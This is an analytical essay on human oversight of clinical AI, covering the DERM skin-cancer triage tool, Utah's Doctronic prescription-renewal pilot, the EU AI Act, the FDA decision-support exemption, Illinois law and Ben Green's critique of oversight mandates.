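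### What second readers caught, and at what cost

A 2023 study by Thomas and colleagues, cited by NICE, reported that second readers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. But NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, adding a second read would raise this only to about 98%.

These figures give a rough estimate of between 90 and 190 overrides for each cancer that second readers catch. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so 10,000 eligible referrals might include 600 cancers. DERM would miss 30 of them, and second readers would catch 18 of those (60%). Most estimates of DERM's specificity, here the share of cancer-free lesions it clears, range from 42% to 73%. It would therefore propose about 4,000 to 6,900 discharges, and second readers would overturn some 1,600 to 3,400 of them, including the 18 cancers.

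But an unnecessary appointment is much less serious than a missed melanoma. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, so the reading fees would be roughly £3,800 to £6,500 per cancer caught, which may seem cheap. The bigger drawback is that patients whose AI results are overturned need dermatologists' time, which the NHS bought the software to save.

In some of these overrides, the second reader may have agreed with DERM that the lesion wasn't cancer but kept the patient on the pathway for another reason. DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion, and clinical experts told NICE that patients with other skin conditions may still need a diagnosis and treatment. NICE doesn't break down the readers' reasons, so the 40% to 50% can't be read as DERM's error rate.

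### NICE's conditions and the current rollout

NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), a draft for consultation, called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance of May 2025 allowed the NHS to use it for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. Services have to monitor DERM's accuracy, and a clinician has to review the results of people with black or brown skin. For other patients, clinician review is one of several extra protections to use "when necessary". NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left these recommendations unchanged.

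The evidence on missed cancers was encouraging but incomplete. Skin Analytics reported that DERM on its own had found 97% of all skin cancers and 95% of melanomas in NHS use up to November 2023. These figures are based on only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions in its data, those that had a final outcome and were assessed by a recent enough version of the software. In one study, DERM found 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from images found 97%, though DERM's true sensitivity could have been as low as 85%. In another, DERM found 96% and dermatologists who saw patients in person found 93.8%. NICE's committee concluded that nothing suggested DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither study tested whether it was equally sensitive.

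NICE kept the review for patients with black or brown skin because so few of them had been studied. One of the two studies included no one with black skin, and people with black skin made up 1% of participants in the other. Skin Analytics' own data showed no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but the numbers were small.

In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced that DERM would go live that autumn in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East, adding to the 25 English trusts already using it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, the rollout will last three years and cover another 9 million people. If NICE's three-year period runs from publication, it ends in May 2028, more than a year before the rollout does. NICE had advised services to consider a possible change in its guidance when negotiating contract length.

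According to the company's latest monitoring data, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and rules out cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. The second figure probably means that 99.5% of the lesions it clears are cancer-free. Since 94% of urgent referrals aren't cancer, discharging patients at random would be right 94% of the time, so the 98% is a better measure of the software's performance. Skin Analytics also says DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers. If it found 98% of those present, it missed about 500 more, though second readers will have caught some of them.

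### Missed cancers after the second read ends

Without a second read, a missed cancer is found only if the patient returns or someone checks later records. Removing the second read can therefore make the AI appear to improve when it hasn't. In the earlier example, DERM misses 30 of 600 cancers. Suppose that one in three patients whose cancer everyone has missed returns while the company is still monitoring results.

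| | With a second read | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers DERM finds | 570 | 570 |
| Misses caught by the second reader | 18 | 0 |
| Misses found when patients return | 4 | 10 |
| Misses that stay unknown | 8 | 20 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| True sensitivity | 95% | 95% |

The recorded sensitivity rises by two percentage points because the service has stopped looking for some of the errors. The rise in Skin Analytics' figure from 97% to 98% may still be real, since a newer version of DERM may well be better. But a service can't safely compare figures from before and after it ended the second read unless it followed up discharged patients equally well in both periods. It would help to match every discharged patient against later cancer diagnoses, as the Copenhagen researchers did with cardiac arrests, but a slow-growing cancer may not be diagnosed for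 years.

Without second readers, a trust also loses their explanations for overriding DERM. If a trust changed its phone cameras and the new pictures made DERM clear more melanomas, a second reader might notice within days that the pictures looked wrong. DERM's algorithm doesn't update itself, but Skin Analytics releases new versions and can't assume that evidence from an old version still applies.

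### What the Utah agreement requires

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants. State and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state and the company signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, which can be extended once by up to a year, and the pilot began in January 2026.

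A patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription service, for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks about side effects, other medications, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not change the treatment, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. It must pass the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, a possible complication or anything outside its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

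The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review in three phases. The parties have signed the agreement, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
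| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of these numbers differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a sample of about 10%. The agreement and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) both give a total of 250 patients. The approved list has at least nine drug classes, so 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the practice may have changed since the parties signed.

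Phase one doesn't end automatically at 250 patients. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety". The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required levels. If nobody sets them before seeing the results, the state and the company could both be tempted to accept whatever they got.

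In phase two, the physician still reviews every decision, but only after the prescription goes out, when she can no longer stop an unsafe one. Her reviews give the state a complete record of disagreements for another 1,000 patients, which DERM's unreviewed discharges don't provide.

### The first five months in Utah

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. After this second review, at least one physician had supported 97% of the recommended renewals.

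The second review could only raise the AI's score, because it covered the renewals that the first physician had questioned but not the 91% that the first physician had accepted. If second physicians had also reviewed those and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 83% of the recommended renewals. The published figures suggest that the second physician agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so many of the first physicians' objections may have been needless. But the state could judge that fairly only by sending some accepted renewals for a second review as well.

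*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, reports that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That suggests the AI's decisions are fairly ordinary. But like g-AMIE's reviewers, the physicians worked from what the AI had gathered, so they could miss any information it had not collected. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work".

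Access to the patient's records could fill some of these gaps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making this access a condition of the pilot (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026), and the slides list stronger record requirements among the pilot's improvements. According to the slides, the state had also removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation. The evaluation matters because Doctronic's own physicians had supplied the first results.

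Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, another co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, but state officials called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The officials seem right not to rush, because each change that makes the AI approve more cases makes the earlier results less relevant, since they came from a more cautious version.

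The pilot was still in phase one after about seven months. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic among four companies with AI pilots in the state.

### What 250 patients without a serious error would prove

After three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between physicians and its AI as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Suppose that phase one ends with 250 reviewed patients and no serious error. If the AI made a serious error with a share p of patients, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be (1 − p)^250. Setting this equal to 5% gives

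p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

By the rule of three (3/250), the true rate of serious errors is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, or 120 per 10,000 patients. If the next 1,000 patients also had none, the limit would fall to 3/1,250, or 0.24%, which is 24 per 10,000.

The limit is much weaker for any one kind of drug. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners and none had a serious error, the serious error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. An average over mostly safe renewals would hide a fault that affected only these patients. Requiring 250 reviews in each drug class, as the law firm described, would have solved much of this problem.

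The calculation also assumes that physicians recognise every serious error they see. If they catch only 60%, finding no serious errors in 250 patients is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. The calculation also applies only to patients like those already reviewed. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe, but results from 250 patients on tablets and creams would provide little evidence that renewing injections is safe.

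### The case for ending review

The argument for reducing human review in England starts with a shortage of dermatologists. NICE cites a 2021 report that found 659 consultants in the English NHS and 159 full-time vacancies. In July 2024 the backlog was 441,000 dermatology appointments. Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of the most dangerous skin cancers end up on non-urgent lists, where patients may wait up to a year. On this view, the time dermatologists spend confirming that moles are harmless delays other patients' diagnoses. Skin Analytics expects the South East rollout to free 13,500 consultant hours a year.

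It is uncertain whether the hours will be saved. NICE's clinical experts pointed out that a patient with a painful rash who leaves the urgent pathway may join the non-urgent queue instead. An established service in which dermatologists assess photographs could also save many appointments without DERM.

Doctronic makes a similar argument about Utah, where all but five counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. The company adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so the AI should be compared with that practice rather than with a careful consultation. Oskowitz has argued that the AI can be more thorough than a rushed visit, according to Medical Economics (2026). This is the company's best argument, since the AI asks every patient about side effects and a busy doctor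 may not.

Doctronic's other evidence is less relevant. Its proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, and Utah officials said this had helped them decide to go ahead. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still suitable. The company's founders also co-wrote the study.

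Supporters of ending review can also argue that reviewers sometimes make things worse. Physicians' edits harmed g-AMIE's diagnoses more often than they improved them, and DERM's second readers kept about a hundred or more patients on the pathway for every cancer they caught. When reviewers perform this badly, removing them may be better for patients than urging them to pay attention.

### The case for keeping it

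The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members feared that patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years, and they objected that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. This addressed the concern about phase one but not about later phases. The harm the board described would also be hard to detect by reviewing renewals one at a time, because each might look reasonable.

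In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence showed them to be safe. It argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't establish safety on its own. The college also warned of automation bias. This bias weakens the case for physician review, since a physician who approves whatever the AI suggests protects nobody. But it is also a good reason not to remove review because of a high agreement rate, since physicians may be agreeing without checking.

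Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. The mix of patients can also change, because people who try an AI renewal service in its first months may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who come later because their clinic has closed.

Lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried about AI use without a clinician, because a missed skin cancer can kill. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs, in which avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group. Participants also preferred tools that clinicians use in GP surgeries to ones that patients use alone at home. The survey didn't cover hospital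 discharge by DERM. People who want both accuracy and a human reviewer may have to choose between them if the reviewer adds little accuracy.

### What continued random review would add

A service can let the AI act alone and have clinicians review a random sample of its classifications. This works like a confirmed-case audit, except that no clinician has accepted the classification first. The reviews show whether the error rate is changing and preserve some of the information clinicians used to provide when they gave reasons for overriding the AI.

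The number of reviews matters more than the percentage. If Doctronic's AI handled 10,000 renewals a month, the agreement's minimum of 5% would mean 500 reviews. If an update raised the rate of serious errors to 1%, those reviews would include about five serious errors, and the chance of including none would be under 1%. With only 400 renewals a month, 5% would mean 20 reviews, and the chance of including none would be 82%. A small service should therefore set a minimum number of reviews, and add more for risky drugs and after every update.

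In the South East of England, Skin Analytics expects DERM to free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each represents one discharged patient, a second read of a random 5% would cover 1,350 patients and cost about £23,000. At the company's reported accuracy, about seven of them would have cancer, and readers who caught 60% of cancers would find about four. If the share of discharged patients with cancer tripled, they would find about 12, enough to prompt an investigation. At the rate of the earlier second readers, they would also send back 540 to 675 of the 1,350 patients, most of them without cancer, using about 2% of the freed appointments.

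## What the law requires of the human reviewer

NICE's conditions for DERM and Utah's agreement with Doctronic each cover a single product. Other laws cover whole classes of clinical software, and they give the human reviewer different roles. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them. US federal law exempts some software from medical device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of its advice. Illinois bars therapists from using an AI's treatment recommendations unless a licensed professional has approved them.

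Suppose hospitals in both Europe and the United States buy the triage-desk software that recommended level 3 for a confused 71-year-old.

### Emergency triage as a high-risk use

The AI Act can classify a system as high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III lists the purposes, and point 5(d), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, applies point 5(d) to software that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if the software makes no diagnosis. The page also applies it to chatbots that judge the urgency of a mental health crisis, and to tools that listen to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition, much as the Copenhagen software did. A tool that only transcribes the calls is outside point 5(d).

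A system can also be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an independent assessor's approval. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who puts the threshold at roughly Class IIa, the second-lowest risk class for devices. An online form that sorts routine requests at a GP surgery could therefore be high-risk, even though it isn't obviously emergency triage.

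The triage-desk software may well qualify on both grounds. If it does, both sets of obligations apply, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The firm adds that a clinician's review doesn't take a system with an Annex III purpose out of the high-risk class, so a hospital can't avoid the Act's high-risk obligations by having a nurse confirm every triage level. These readings come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, which are not binding.

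### What Article 14 asks of the software

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and stop it. They must also be free to ignore or override its output in any particular case.

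For the triage nurse, this would mean knowing that the software has no field for confusion and what it does when the oxygen reading is blank. Article 14 doesn't list what must appear on her screen, and it qualifies all these abilities with the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

The law also allows a triage level to take effect before anyone confirms it, although the nurse must be able to override it. Confirmation is compulsory when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The legislators didn't require anything similar for triage. A hospital could let the software's levels take effect at once and have a senior nurse watch the queue, so long as this oversight was effective and suited to the risk.

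Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on it. This is a weak requirement, since people who are aware of the bias can still miss errors. Qazi's physicians still did worse with wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty would be hard to enforce. It also objects that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, the maker of triage software can add an on-screen warning, but it doesn't control how many patients a nurse has waiting.

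### What the hospital must do and keep

The hospital is the "deployer", and its duties are in Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must tell patients that the system is used to help make decisions about them. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative, which gives it a reason to fix a monitor that sends blank oxygen readings.

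A triage nurse who needs a manager's permission to depart from the AI's level, or who expects trouble for doing so, arguably lacks the authority the law requires. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for smaller companies, warns that an organisational chart is not enough to prove oversight. The evidence it lists includes a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what should trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system did not work as expected.

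Hospitals must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if they control those logs. Neither Article 26 nor Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events, mentions overrides. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* treats an override as something to log under Article 12. That reading is sensible because Article 12 covers events that help people monitor the system, and overrides clearly do. But if a nurse enters her level in the hospital's record system rather than in the AI, a lawyer could argue that the AI never generated a log of the override. Six months may also be too short, because a confirmed-case audit needs the patient's later course and some missed illnesses take longer than that to become apparent.

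The law does not explicitly require anyone to analyse the overrides, but Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". The hospital must therefore review overrides every month if the provider's instructions require it, but otherwise it could probably meet the duty in some other way. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. A hospital would find it hard to justify leaving override comments unread if hundreds of them reported that breathless patients were rated too low.

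Providers have a separate duty to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on this, with a voluntary template for a monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027. The Commission could easily use the guidance to ask for records of overrides and an audit of confirmed cases.

### The EU timetable as of December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for medical devices. A week before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for devices, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. If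 a tool is high-risk both as an Annex III use and as a medical device, its provider follows the approval procedure in device law. But the amendment sets no separate start date for such tools, so the maker of the triage software would be wise to prepare for December 2027.

Hospitals and providers must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", though the July amendment made clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level.

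Software already in use may be exempt for much longer. The high-risk rules will apply to a system first sold before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can keep selling the same model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this may include systems in many public hospitals. A private hospital could use an unchanged triage tool indefinitely without any of these duties.

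This gives providers an incentive to leave some faults unrepaired. Suppose overrides show that the software under-triages older patients, and the best repair is to redesign the model. Redesigning it could bring the whole system under the high-risk rules, whereas leaving the fault alone would not. A small correction might not count as a significant change, but a provider that retrained its model on overrides every few months could hardly be confident of that.

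The AI Act's requirements for medical devices may also narrow. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the Act need not apply. It may limit Article 14, among other provisions, but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent overseers and keep logs even if the provider's design duties moved into device law. Eglovitch describes a December 2025 proposal that would go further and make device law the main rulebook for medical AI.

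### The American test: could the clinician check the basis?

American law starts from a different question, which is whether the software is a medical device at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page explains that Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device in 2016. Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from certain instruments.
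2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the first of these, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* describes the other three.

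The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight in addition to their other safeguards. Under the fourth criterion in US law, by contrast, a clinician's ability to review the advice is part of the reason for not regulating the software as a device. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a nurse's failure to read the explanation doesn't by itself turn the software into a device.

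The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, then replaced it with another version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The 2022 version considered urgent decisions under the third criterion and treated them as outside the kind of support that Congress exempted. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now considers them under the fourth. The reasoning is that a clinician who must decide quickly may have no time to review the basis of a recommendation. The CITI Program notes that the guidance also describes automation bias as a particular risk in urgent settings. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is.

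This describes the problem better than the AI Act does, because it covers the reviewer who is skilled, well informed and fully aware of automation bias but has too little time to review anything.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that most urgent tools remain devices despite the move. It cites the FDA's example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The triage-desk software would probably be a device too, because it predicts critical care and emergency surgery and the nurse has a few minutes at most. But Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A tool that sorts online requests for appointments next week might pass the fourth criterion if it displayed its reasons.

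To pass, the software or its labelling should give the clinician the information the FDA recommends. The CITI Program lists this as the intended patients and users, the required inputs, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, its known limitations, and the patient-specific factors behind each output. The software should also flag missing or unusual inputs, such as a blank oxygen reading.

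The exemption doesn't require anyone to carry out the review, log it or study the overrides. If the triage software is a device, the FDA's requirements apply mainly to its maker. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they would not normally have to report a cluster of overrides in which nurses corrected the AI in time.

An intake chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the third criterion covers only support for professionals. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't address such tools, though the FDA's existing policies on software for patients still apply.

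### Illinois: a licensed professional must approve

In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which comes much closer to requiring human review before AI output is used. A therapist may not let an AI produce treatment recommendations or plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. The professional remains fully responsible for the system's output, and the state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

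Illinois forbids some uses of AI even when a clinician reviews the output. An AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. A chatbot that interviews people about their depression before a clinician sees them, as Limbic Access does in England, could well break these rules.

The law wouldn't cover the triage software when it sorts patients with coughs. But if a mental health clinic used a similar tool to recommend how intensive a client's treatment should be, a licensed mental health professional would have to approve each recommendation, and an ordinary triage nurse would not usually hold the right licence. The Act sets no standard for this review, such as what the professional must see or how long she must spend, so a log full of approvals made in two seconds each would look compliant.

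| | EU AI Act | FDA exemption | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must review? | Competent staff must oversee the tool, but needn't confirm each level | Nobody, but a clinician must be able to | A licensed mental health professional, for treatment recommendations |
| What must the reviewer be able to see? | Enough to understand the tool's limits and interpret its output | The basis of each recommendation | Not specified |
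| What must the hospital or clinic log? | Logs the system generates, for at least six months; overrides not named | Nothing | No rule on approvals or overrides |
| Must anyone analyse overrides? | Not expressly, but monitoring may require it | No | No |
| Does it apply in December 2026? | Not yet | Yes | Yes |

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

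He argues first, on empirical grounds, that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often make the results worse. He then argues that when a law relies on human reviewers anyway, their presence reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial tool without having to defend the tool itself. When something goes wrong, the reviewing official takes the blame rather than the people who built or bought the system.

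Utah replied to its medical board that a physician was still reviewing every decision, which is an example of the reassurance Green has in mind. Nobody had published how many of the AI's errors those physicians would catch.

Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution rather than simply remove the human. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public could review and reject the agency's case.

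One answer to Green's complaint is that a review gate makes somebody responsible. Without one, when a patient is left at the wrong level, the vendor may blame the hospital's data and the hospital may blame the vendor's model. A gate does give a named person the power to change the level, but this doesn't resolve the complaint, because that person may have had no realistic chance of noticing the error. Holding a triage nurse responsible for a fault that only an audit could reveal is unfair to her and does nothing for the next patient. The answer is stronger if the hospital is responsible for whether the gate works and the nurse only for what she could reasonably have seen. Article 26 partly reflects this division, since it requires the hospital to provide reviewers with competence, authority and support.

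A hospital can test a gate before relying on it, because a gate is a procedure. At the invented clinic, the AI is wrong in 8% of cases and reviewers needlessly override 4% of its correct levels, so the gate removes more errors than it adds only if reviewers catch more than 46% of the wrong levels. Suppose the clinic gives its own nurses 100 simulated cases with wrong levels and they catch 60. The true catch rate is then probably between 50% and 69%, which is high enough, at least under test conditions. If they catch 30, the clinic knows before any patient is involved that it needs a different gate or a different AI.

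Green's general claim is consistent with many of the experiments in which the AI gave wrong advice, but the evidence doesn't show that every review gate fails. Hotline workers in Allegheny County partly corrected faulty scores because they could consult the original records. Testing can distinguish a gate like theirs from one where the reviewer sees only the AI's summary.

This reply concedes much to Green, who asks for the same kind of evidence. Green and a defender of gates still disagree about what to do when nobody has done the test. Green would not allow the algorithm, while the defender would allow it with a human watching, arguing that some review is better than none. The defender's position is reasonable only if review does no harm, and g-AMIE's reviewers give us reason to doubt that, because they worsened its diagnoses more often than they improved them. Green's default seems safer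 for a tool that can leave a patient with sepsis in the waiting room.

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's exemption yet sets a minimum catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers must catch, and Illinois requires only approval. Article 14 of the AI Act could support such a minimum, because a hospital's nurses can hardly oversee a system "effectively" if they miss most of its errors. The European Commission must write guidelines on how to apply Article 14 and, under the July amendment, Article 26. It could use them to ask providers and hospitals for catch rates measured on the staff who will do the reviewing.
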